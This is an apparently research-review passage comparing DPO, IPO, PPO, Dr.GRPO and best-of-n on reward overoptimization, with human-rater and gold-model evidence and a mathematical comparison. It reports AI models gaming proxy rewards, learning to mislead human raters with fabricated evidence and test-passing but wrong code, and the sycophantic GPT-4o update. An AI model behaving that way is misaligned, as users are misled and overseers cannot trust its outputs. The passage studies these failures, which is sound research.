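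"Overoptimization" is therefore a reasonable name if it means that more training on an imperfect objective lowers quality, but the name doesn't establish that the mechanism is the one familiar from PPO. The objective here is the loss on a limited set of preference pairs. Its flaws include biased labels, such as those favoring longer responses, and a failure to fully determine how the model should treat responses outside the dataset. Win rates alone can't distinguish between these two sources of error.

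### Limits of win rates

A win rate can't exceed 100%, so it compresses differences between good policies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one more unit of reward raises a policy's expected win rate by 23 percentage points if it is tied with its opponent, but by only 3 points if it is already three units ahead. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison on the summarization task, seven of eight methods scored between 90% and 93%. With 500 comparisons, the standard error at that level is about 1.3 points, so the results could hardly have distinguished these methods even if they differed in quality.

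Win rates also don't measure how badly a policy loses. If nine in ten of a policy's summaries are one unit of reward better than the opponent's and the tenth is ten units worse, its expected win rate is 66%, although its average reward is slightly below the opponent's. If overoptimization first shows up as occasional nonsense, average gold reward would start to fall before the win rate does. The win-rate peaks in the direct-method experiments may therefore come later than gold-reward peaks would for the same policies.

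The judge's preferences also affect the result. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Nguyen and colleagues evaluated each method with both a trained reward model and GPT-4. Length-corrected DPO beat ordinary DPO by 83.9% to 81.8% according to the reward model, but lost by 58.0% to 71.1% according to GPT-4. If GPT-4 favors long answers as human raters do, it may also keep scoring a policy highly for a while after people would have noticed a decline.

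Other comparisons are more reassuring about model judges. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models from different companies rank nine training settings, and the two rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for every model size of at least 1.7 billion parameters. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar in quality to rank. Agreement between two language models rules out one judge's quirks as the explanation for a ranking, but both may have learned the same biases from similar training data.

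## Offline and online training compared on the same preferences

In the win-rate experiments on Pythia, every policy trained offline, on a fixed set of response pairs that it hadn't generated. Those results can't show whether the later decline comes from the direct losses or from the fixed data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated the two by using the same IPO loss to train policies offline, on recorded pairs, and online, on pairs of responses that the policies had just sampled.

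It isn't obvious that online training should do better here. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each new sample receives a true reward, which adds information. In this experiment, the new samples are labeled by a proxy model trained on the same recorded pairs as the offline policy. If the information in those pairs were the only limit on quality, both policies should end up about equally good.

### One loss, two sources of responses

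The gold model was an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which takes two responses together and estimates the probability that one is better, instead of scoring each separately. It relabeled the pairs in four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users judge chatbots side by side.

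The team trained the offline policy directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs. They then followed the online DPO procedure, in which the proxy judged pairs of new responses, but used the IPO loss. Each policy and proxy had 770 million parameters. The proxy slightly favored one position in the pair, and online training easily exploited this bias, so the team ran the proxy on each pair in both orders and used the difference between the two outputs.

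The gold model also compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model. A 50% win rate therefore meant matching a policy that had optimized the gold preferences directly. All prompts came from the training data, so the experiment doesn't test how well the policies handle new ones.

Tuning favored the offline policies. Tang and colleagues varied the offline policies' learning rate, $\beta$ and training length and pooled the results, but used one fixed setting for the online policies. That setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it carefully for summarization, so the online policies were at less of a disadvantage on the summarization dataset.

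On all four datasets, win rate rose and then fell with KL divergence under both kinds of training. Online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence and had higher best win rates on every dataset. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The difference in best win rates is the more reliable result, because it doesn't depend on KL divergence being a fair measure of optimization for both methods. But online training used more computation, since it had to train a proxy and sample new responses throughout.

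The same gold model labeled the offline policies' training pairs and judged their responses, so the labels were correct by the experiment's own standard. Wrong labels therefore can't explain the policies' decline, but misleading shortcuts or responses outside the dataset could.

### The order of the training data

One possible explanation for the gap is coverage. An online policy changes as it trains, so its training data covers a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset does, including the kinds that an optimized policy would produce. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained new offline policies on the saved data.

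With the pairs in their original order, offline training repeats the online run, because it starts from the same policy and makes the same updates. The team confirmed this, although losing even one or two batches made the runs diverge. When they shuffled the pairs, the data had the same coverage as the online run, but most of the gap between offline and online training remained. Chatbot Arena was a partial exception, where offline training on the shuffled pairs came close to the online result.

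The order matters because a preference pair indicates only which of two responses is better. An untrained policy would hardly ever produce either of two responses written near the end of the online run, so changing their relative probability does little to improve what it writes. In the original order, the policy currently tends to produce both responses, so favoring the better one changes its behavior directly. Tang and colleagues offer a similar explanation but don't test it separately.

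Performance stayed level with a small amount of shuffling and fell only when the order became substantially random. The samples therefore have to come from a policy similar to the current one, though the two don't have to be identical.

### Better responses and closer responses

Another possible explanation is that the recorded responses were poor. To test this, the team generated new pairs with the final online policies, which had high win rates, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the reference policy and remained far worse than the online policies that generated the pairs.

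This conflicts with the theory behind the method. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data, the exact minimum of the offline IPO loss is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,p(y \succ \mu)/\beta}$$

where $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. With a small $\beta$, this policy should concentrate on responses that usually beat the data. But like DPO's derivation, the formula assumes full coverage and training to the exact minimum. Tang and colleagues suspect the coverage assumption. A strong policy writes a narrow range of responses, so its pairs don't show how those responses compare with the mediocre ones that the reference policy usually writes.

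Two further datasets helped to separate the quality of the responses from their closeness to the reference policy:

| Where the two responses came from | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, similar to two reference-policy samples | Among the best |
| Reference policy and online policy at step 800 | Also among the best, depending on the task |
| Online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 | Worse |
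| Online policy at step 4,000, both responses | Worse |

Offline training benefited from pairs in which at least one response came from the reference policy. A large difference in quality between the two responses didn't help by itself, as the pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 show. Data that includes the reference policy's responses resembles the first stage of online training, which compares responses the policy already tends to write. Offline training on such data can make a useful first improvement, but the data then stays fixed while the policy's responses change. Developers using DPO or IPO may therefore gain less from buying pairs of excellent answers from a much stronger model than from labeling their own model's answers.

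### Classifying and generating

Direct methods train a policy to rank pairs of responses, but Tang and colleagues found that online policies wrote the best responses despite ranking pairs poorly. They measured each policy's ranking accuracy using its implicit reward. The proxy preference models ranked 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, and the offline policies at most about 70%. The online policies stayed just below 50% on the recorded pairs, which is worse than guessing.

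Among offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate, as in the Pythia experiments. The online policies show that a policy can write well without learning to rank the recorded pairs at all. Online training doesn't require that skill, because as soon as a policy gets slightly better at ranking one batch, its responses change, and the next batch comes from the new responses.

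Both kinds of training also produced the familiar drop in the likelihood of the recorded preferred responses, and the drop was steeper offline. Unlike offline training, online training can correct the policy when probability shifts to a bad response, because that response becomes more likely to appear in a later batch, where the proxy can reject it.

None of the policies, including those trained online, could rank their own samples better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exact optimum would rank them perfectly because it boosts better responses more. Online training therefore also ended far from that optimum, despite its higher win rates.

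### A simpler loss and larger policies

The gap between online and offline training might have been a side effect of IPO, which pushes the two responses in each pair apart. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a best-of-2 loss, which trains the policy to imitate the better response and ignores the other. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets. On Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well, or slightly better at large KL divergences. The responses in that dataset came from many chatbots, probably much stronger than a 770-million-parameter policy, so imitating the better ones may have been enough.

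With this imitation loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. This fits the explanation of why data order matters under IPO. Imitation raises the probability of a good response even if the policy would rarely have written it, so the policy can learn at any time from responses generated late in online training. Coverage therefore seems to explain the gap between offline and online training for imitation, and data order matters more for losses that compare responses.

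The online best-of-2 loss is also the closest this experiment comes to best-of-n. If a policy imitated each round's winners perfectly and the proxy ranked responses consistently, two rounds would be equivalent to best-of-4 and ten rounds to best-of-1,024, which is about 5.9 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. A fixed set of pairs from the reference policy allows only one such round, or 0.19 nats. Real training imitates the winners much less exactly. Because the experiment has no best-of-n arm, it can't show where best-of-n would peak against the same proxy.

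Increasing policy size narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters while keeping the same proxy. Larger policies reached higher peak win rates at similar KL divergences, in line with Gao and colleagues' finding. On two of three tasks, offline policies trained on shuffled online data came much closer to the online policies as size increased. The gap shrank more slowly for offline policies trained on the original pairs. Even 11 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the results don't show whether the remaining gap would disappear at larger sizes.

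### How the proxy loses accuracy

Online training shares a weakness with PPO because the proxy has to evaluate responses increasingly unlike its training data. Tang and colleagues measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on pairs from different stages of an online run. The proxy was more accurate than either kind of policy throughout, but its accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the recorded data. Each estimate used only 64 pairs and could easily be off by 6 percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than the individual values.

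This decline helps explain the fall in win rate. Early in training, the proxy usually picks the better response, and most updates improve the policy. Later, more of its choices are wrong, and each wrong choice trains the policy to produce more responses like the worse one.

Quality can start to fall while the proxy is still right more than half the time. Suppose the proxy picks the better response in 60% of pairs. If the two responses differ by 1 unit of gold reward when it is right and by 2 units when it is wrong, the chosen response is worse than the rejected one by an average of $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$ units. The point where quality peaks therefore depends on the size of the proxy's mistakes as well as how often it makes them.

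*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found the same drift with Dr.GRPO. This method is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. In summarization runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50% as the KL divergence grew. The gold reward collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising.

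The paper proposes giving less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage. With this weighting, the proxy's accuracy stayed around 60% and gold reward didn't collapse. In a separate test, periodically retraining the reward model to suit the changing policy raised the final win rate of ordinary Dr.GRPO from 21.0% to 57.6%, although only in one run. Both results support the view that the proxy's loss of accuracy causes much of the decline, since limiting that loss prevented most of the decline.

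### DPO and Dr.GRPO on one summarization task

The same paper compared Dr.GRPO with DPO on this task. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled about 116,000 pairs of summaries from the reference policy. The same model also compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones. The reference policy's own summaries beat the human-written ones 15.7% of the time.

| Method | Best win rate during training | Final win rate |
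|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.8% ± 2.0 | 21.0% ± 5.4 |

Dr.GRPO lost about 35 points after its peak, and DPO lost 3. One of the final Dr.GRPO summaries was a string of slash-separated fragments about "possible dates" and "options available" that barely conveyed the post's subject. The final Dr.GRPO policies also had win rates of only 28.6% and 13.3% under two other judge models, so the collapse wasn't specific to the gold model.

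The difference in final win rates is far too large to be noise, but the difference in peak win rates could be. The Dr.GRPO figures are averages over three runs, each with its own reference policy, preference data and reward model, and the ± values are standard deviations across those runs. The DPO figures have no ± values and appear to come from one run. If DPO varied as much between runs as Dr.GRPO did, the 3.5-point gap between peaks could easily arise by chance. Picking the best of many checkpoints also inflates the peak, more so for a method whose win rate fluctuates more.

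The comparison isn't matched on KL divergence either. For Dr.GRPO, the team tried six KL penalties from 0 to 0.2 and chose 0.01 because it gave the best final win rate. With that penalty, gold reward peaked around 100 nats. They also reported the best of several DPO settings, but not how far the DPO policy moved. DPO may have held up better because its policy moved less, and a run with a smaller $\beta$ might have declined more.

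The collapse also depended on the reward model. With five times as many preference pairs, Dr.GRPO finished at 63.3% in a single run, well above either DPO figure. With the original amount of data and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Dr.GRPO improved from 27.3% to 66.9%. But on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the same Qwen model fell from 37.8% to 26.9%, worse than before training. The paper reports no DPO results for these settings. The comparison shows that performance can fall much further with reinforcement learning than with DPO when the reward model is weak, but it provides only limited evidence that reinforcement learning peaks higher.

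### How fresh the samples need to be

Later experiments with larger models confirm the advantage of online training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started every run from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. To label responses, every method used the same program to check final answers in mathematics and the same reward model for general instructions. Offline DPO used responses sampled from the starting model, the kind of data that had worked well in the 2024 experiment. Every few steps, semi-online DPO updated the model that generated the responses.

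| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | Instructions (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly on mathematics. On the instruction benchmarks, GRPO led on ArenaHard, while online DPO led on AlpacaEval by 83.1% to 75.2%. Both methods clearly beat offline DPO. Using fresh samples mattered more than the choice between training on pairs and using a policy gradient.

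In mathematics, offline DPO finished about 5 points behind online training, even though checking an answer leaves little room for reward error. Some of the online advantage must therefore come from training on responses that match the policy's current ability.

In the online and semi-online runs on general instructions, responses grew longer because the reward model favored length, a common form of reward exploitation. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by selecting checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward, so the scores come from well-chosen checkpoints and give little indication of how far each method's performance would eventually fall. Training online DPO on general instructions also reduced its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss that the reward model's score didn't prevent. The team didn't report the same test for offline DPO.

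Slightly old samples also worked in other studies. On mathematics, updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, but the same interval made training unstable on general instructions. *Humanline* (2025) got its best results on instructions by sampling new responses every 32 steps. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that summarization policies generally got worse as their training data aged, and that online DPO was less affected by old data than the other losses tested, especially with larger policies. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), further rounds of DPO on new responses gave a better curve of gold reward against KL divergence than offline DPO.

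However, online training isn't better under every reward. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compared GRPO with an offline form of DPO, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model. When the reward combined several components, GRPO became unstable and the offline method did better. With a single reward based on the final search results, GRPO reached the higher reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training with DPO made reward hacking worse during later online training of reasoning models.

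### From online IPO to PPO

Tang and colleagues chose IPO because the same loss works with recorded or new responses, whereas PPO is designed for the policy's own samples. Their results still bear on policy-gradient methods, because online IPO is closely related to them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proved that its average update is proportional to

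$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\left(p(y\succ\pi) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This update is a policy gradient with a KL penalty, where the reward is the probability $p(y\succ\pi)$ that response $y$ beats a response from the current policy. The equivalence holds only when the responses are freshly sampled from that policy. With recorded pairs, the average is over the dataset instead, and the update no longer has this form.

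A probability can't exceed 1, unlike a reward model's score, so a response that the proxy greatly overrates counts for only a little more than one it rates slightly above all others. In PPO and Dr.GRPO, a single response can get a very large reward, so these methods may exploit the proxy's extreme errors faster than online IPO did.

Direct comparisons of policy-gradient methods with online preference methods give mixed results. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports almost identical results for online DPO and PPO on a summarization benchmark. With 410-million-parameter Pythia policies, online DPO won 85% of comparisons and PPO 86%, at nearly the same distance from the reference policy, measured by perplexity. In the *Online Preference Optimisation* paper, a judge model preferred online IPO's summaries to those of a simpler policy-gradient method 79.1% of the time. But the team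 selected the policy-gradient checkpoint after 10,000 steps and let the other methods train for up to 30,000, and they didn't match the policies on KL divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, found that this offline method outperformed PPO on a task of writing text with positive sentiment. DPO achieved a higher true reward at every KL divergence they measured, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself. PPO had no reward errors to exploit in that version, so its shortfall must have come from inefficient optimization. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that online training peaks higher against a learned proxy.

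## Evidence from human raters and from models in use

Most of the experiments described so far used a model as the judge. Studies with human judges usually compare a few policies instead of tracing a full curve, but they can show whether people notice the decline measured in the synthetic experiments and whether they rank the methods in the same order.

### Human preference during optimization

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. In one experiment, the team trained PPO policies with different KL penalties against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on about 47,000 of these comparisons. The labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those that the posts' authors had written. Light optimization made people prefer the policy's summaries more often. With heavier optimization,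 their preference fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, until the predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. The rise and fall under PPO therefore occurs with human raters as well as with gold reward models.

The paper prints eight summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats. They still convey the rough gist of each post, but all eight contain three question marks in a row and end with a plea that includes "pls". A separate test suggests a source for these pleas. The team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters weren't asking for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had apparently learned to favor summaries that ask for help, as many Reddit posts do. The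 team ran this test on a later reward model than the one in the optimization experiment, so the link to the pleas is plausible but unproven.

The reward model had also been trained on very little text from optimized policies. By the paper's counts, about 2,600 of the 47,000 comparisons included a PPO summary, and the policy that wrote those summaries was only 1.8 nats from its starting point. The team later added about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from PPO policies at 3.8 to 19 nats, and trained a new reward model on all the comparisons. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy optimized against the new model ended 18 nats from its starting point, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. This fits the argument for repeated rounds of feedback, although better training settings also helped the later reward model.

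The best-of-n experiment went up to 2,048 samples, or 6.6 nats. It compared three reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level when ROUGE was the proxy. With the same optimizer, the choice of proxy greatly affected how much optimization was useful. The study doesn't show whether best-of-n or PPO degrades faster, because the two sweeps covered such different distances.

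The labelers also found optimized summaries harder to tell apart. Two labelers agreed on about 70% of pairs from the supervised models but on only 60% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy, with a standard error of 6 points. The larger reward model's agreement with the labelers also fell, from about 70% to 62%. Some of the proxy's loss of accuracy during online training may therefore come from harder comparisons rather than exploited errors. This effect doesn't appear with a gold reward model, which gives every pair a definite ranking even when people would disagree.

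### WebGPT and the order of the methods

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) directly compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-3 models to search the web through a text-based browser and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", citing references. The models first learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers. The team used about 16,000 of these to train reward models and the rest for evaluation.

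With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned starting model's answers 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO policy's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 units of reward, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much. Applying best-of-n to the PPO policy gave little improvement over best-of-n alone.

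Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations for these results. Best-of-n uses more computation for each answer, and in this task it can visit many more websites and then judge what it found. Unlike PPO, it needs no tuning. The reward model may also have been more reliable on the kind of text that best-of-n selects, because most of the comparisons came from fine-tuned and best-of-n policies. When the two methods are combined, PPO makes the policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n has fewer distinct candidates to choose from.

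The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the team varied $n$ but reported human preferences for only one PPO policy at each model size. The 58% could come from a policy whose training stopped before or after its peak.

Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate data to predict human preferences. It predicted them well for best-of-n, but the team recommends it only for policies that haven't been trained with reinforcement learning. If that limitation is general, gold reward models approximate human judgment better for best-of-n than for PPO, and gold-reward experiments may understate how much quality PPO loses.

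### Human and simulated labels in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found the opposite order. Sixteen crowdworkers compared pairs of responses that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had generated for 10,000 general instructions. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and optimized against it in several ways. For 805 other instructions, crowdworkers then compared the resulting responses with those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

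| Method | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 44.3% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% |
| PPO | 55.1% |

Expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on best-of-n winners, kept little of the gain from best-of-n here. PPO's lead of 4.4 points over best-of-n is suggestive but not conclusive. The win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the lead is just under two standard errors of the difference if the two estimates are independent.

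The conflict with WebGPT has no single obvious cause. AlpacaFarm's instructions involved no browsing, so best-of-n couldn't benefit from many separate searches. Sampling more candidates also seems to have stopped helping, since best-of-16 had already achieved 51%. PPO's win rate typically peaked very early in a run of 390 steps, so its score depends on choosing a good checkpoint. Length may also have helped PPO, since the crowdworkers preferred longer responses and the average response grew from 278 characters before optimization to 570 with best-of-16 and about 637 with PPO.

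Dubois and colleagues tested for overoptimization by increasing the number of PPO steps and of samples in best-of-n and expert iteration. With human labels and human judges, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. They repeated the experiment with two sets of simulated labels. One set came from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The other came from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt.

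| Source of labels | Variability | Win rate eventually falls | Human win rate of a PPO policy trained on these labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators with flipped labels | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

Variability here is how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but it was far more consistent with itself. The team suggests that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails sooner. Randomly flipping labels also seemed to cause overoptimization on its own, though the effect was strongest in combination with the varied annotators. Coste and colleagues later found that overoptimization depends on label noise in best-of-n too.

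The source of the labels also changed the ranking of the methods. Under GPT-4's labels, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Experiments with one clean, consistent labeler may therefore favor best-of-n by removing the errors that large $n$ would expose. However, GPT-4 also judged the responses in that version, so the win rates show only that there was no decline by GPT-4's own standard, and people might have noticed one.

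This human evidence does not cover direct preference methods. The two OpenAI studies predate DPO. Dubois and colleagues evaluated DPO only with simulated annotators, and it tied with PPO at a 46.8% win rate.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

These studies treat people's preferences as the truth, but people make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers, which made it possible to check the raters' judgments too. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

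The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. This resembled the raters' own method, which was usually to write two or three simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between true correctness and the raters' verdicts.

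Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each answer in the question-answering task, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They evaluated outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which came from the optimized model, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
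| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column includes only questions that both the original and the optimized model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions with both models and spent slightly longer on the optimized model's programs, so they weren't less careful with the optimized outputs.

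After training, the question-answering model's wrong answers had more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model's code had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading it. In one case, the optimized model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But the optimized program passed every test the rater wrote, while the original failed the first one.

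Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more correct, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This comparison keeps PPO fixed and changes only the reward, so it supports attributing the problem to the flawed reward rather than to PPO. It doesn't show how another optimizer would have behaved with the same flawed reward.

Best-of-n might have done less harm on the programming task, depending on the problem. With a pass-or-fail reward, all passing programs tie, and best-of-n picks among them at random. For each problem, the share of passing programs that are correct therefore stays the same at any $n$. If 20% of the original model's programs are correct and another 20% pass only the simple tests, best-of-n approaches 50% correct as $n$ grows. PPO can change this share, for instance by learning a style of program that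 passes the simple tests and fails the other tests. However, on a problem that the original model almost never solves, best-of-n would also return mostly false passes. Without a best-of-n arm, we can't tell which case was more common.

These results also weaken the evidence from human preference curves. If raters miss more errors as optimization proceeds, their approval can keep rising after correctness has stopped improving, so a curve based on approval will peak too late. Nakano and colleagues had already warned that their procedure rewards models for choosing references that look convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

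### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the product's main model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the failure the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

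According to that account, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users liked the answers, and similar qualities. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI believed can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also believed that its changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It named changes to the model's use of memory and to its training data as other possible contributors.

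The tests before release missed the problem for different reasons. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model, but the trial was a weak check on a reward based on user approval, because flattery can win approval in a trial just as it can earn a thumbs-up. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released it.

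The case shows that a reward signal can go wrong in a carefully tested product. It is much weaker evidence about the optimizer, because OpenAI's account includes no version of the model trained on the same signals with a direct preference method or selected with best-of-n. The account also doesn't isolate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is OpenAI's judgement.

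### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking across three ways of optimizing a system: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that it reuses. The paper builds on the hypothesis, from the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), that hacking arises because scores compress complex human goals, optimization amplifies the scores' flaws, and policies and evaluators adapt to each other.

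Wahi uses a different kind of evidence for each route. The evidence for weights is Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiments, and for selection it is a study of best-of-n and related methods by Khalaf and colleagues. For prompts, Wahi relies on their own work on production systems. In one system, an automated prompt revision raised a language-model judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision achieved this by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects. On a set of 47 contract-analysis cases, an exploit raised the pass rate to 100%, compared with 68.1% without it. Wahi notes that these observations didn't come from a controlled comparison of the three routes.

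The paper's only direct comparison is a calculation with five possible outputs and invented scores. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, true reward under best-of-n rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at eight samples, then falls to 0.10 at thousands of samples. The tilted policy, which represents changes to the weights, peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40. A restricted family of policies, which represents prompts, ends at 0.60. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, true reward under best-of-n and the tilted policy falls from the start, and the restricted family ends at 0.04. The endpoints depend on how far each sweep went, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a method that looks safe with one reward error can perform very badly with another.

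Reports on deployed models seldom include a comparison with an otherwise identical model optimized by another method. A fair test would apply each method to the same starting model with the same preference data, increase optimization in steps, and have people check the results for correctness as well as appeal. Counting public incidents can't replace such a test, because if most large developers use reinforcement learning, most incidents will involve it even if other methods exploit reward errors just as readily.

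## Mathematical analysis of best-of-n and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

The result of a training run depends on the algorithm, the learning rate and the stopping point as well as the objective. Best-of-n and the tilted policy, which is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective, both have formulas, so they can be compared mathematically without a training run. The comparison shows how much of the difference between best-of-n and PPO comes from the objective, and which kinds of reward error make gold reward fall.

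### Two ways of favoring high scores

Let $u$ again be a response's percentile by proxy reward among the reference policy's responses, so that best-of-n has density $n u^{n-1}$. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a response's score equals its percentile, and the tilted policy has density

$$\frac{\lambda\, e^{\lambda u}}{e^{\lambda}-1}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the price per nat in the objective. At $n = 4$ and $\lambda = 4.8$, both policies have an average percentile of 0.8, and their densities are similar:

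| Percentile u | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.636 nats for best-of-4 and about 0.617 nats for the tilted policy with the same average score. The tilted policy's KL must be lower, because no other policy reaches that score with a smaller KL. The gap is largest at $n = 3$, at 0.023 nats, and is below 0.005 nats by $n = 10$.

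A small change to best-of-n closes most of this gap. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proposed Best-of-Poisson in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. For each prompt, the method draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra samples with mean $\mu$, and returns the highest-scoring one. Sometimes it draws no extra samples, so it can still return a low-scoring response, as the tilted policy can. At the same average score, its KL is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted policy's. A developer could use it to test many strengths of KL-regularized optimization without training a model for each one.

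These figures assume evenly spread scores. The spacing of the scores affects the tilted policy but not best-of-n. If the scores follow a normal distribution, tilting shifts the distribution upward without changing its width, and a shift of $c$ standard deviations gives a KL of $c^2/2$ nats. At the KL of best-of-1,000, which is 5.9 nats, the tilted policy's average score is 3.44 standard deviations above the reference policy's. Best-of-1,000 reaches 3.24, or 94% of that, and best-of-4 reaches 91% of the optimum at its own KL. The match is therefore looser for normally distributed scores, but still good.

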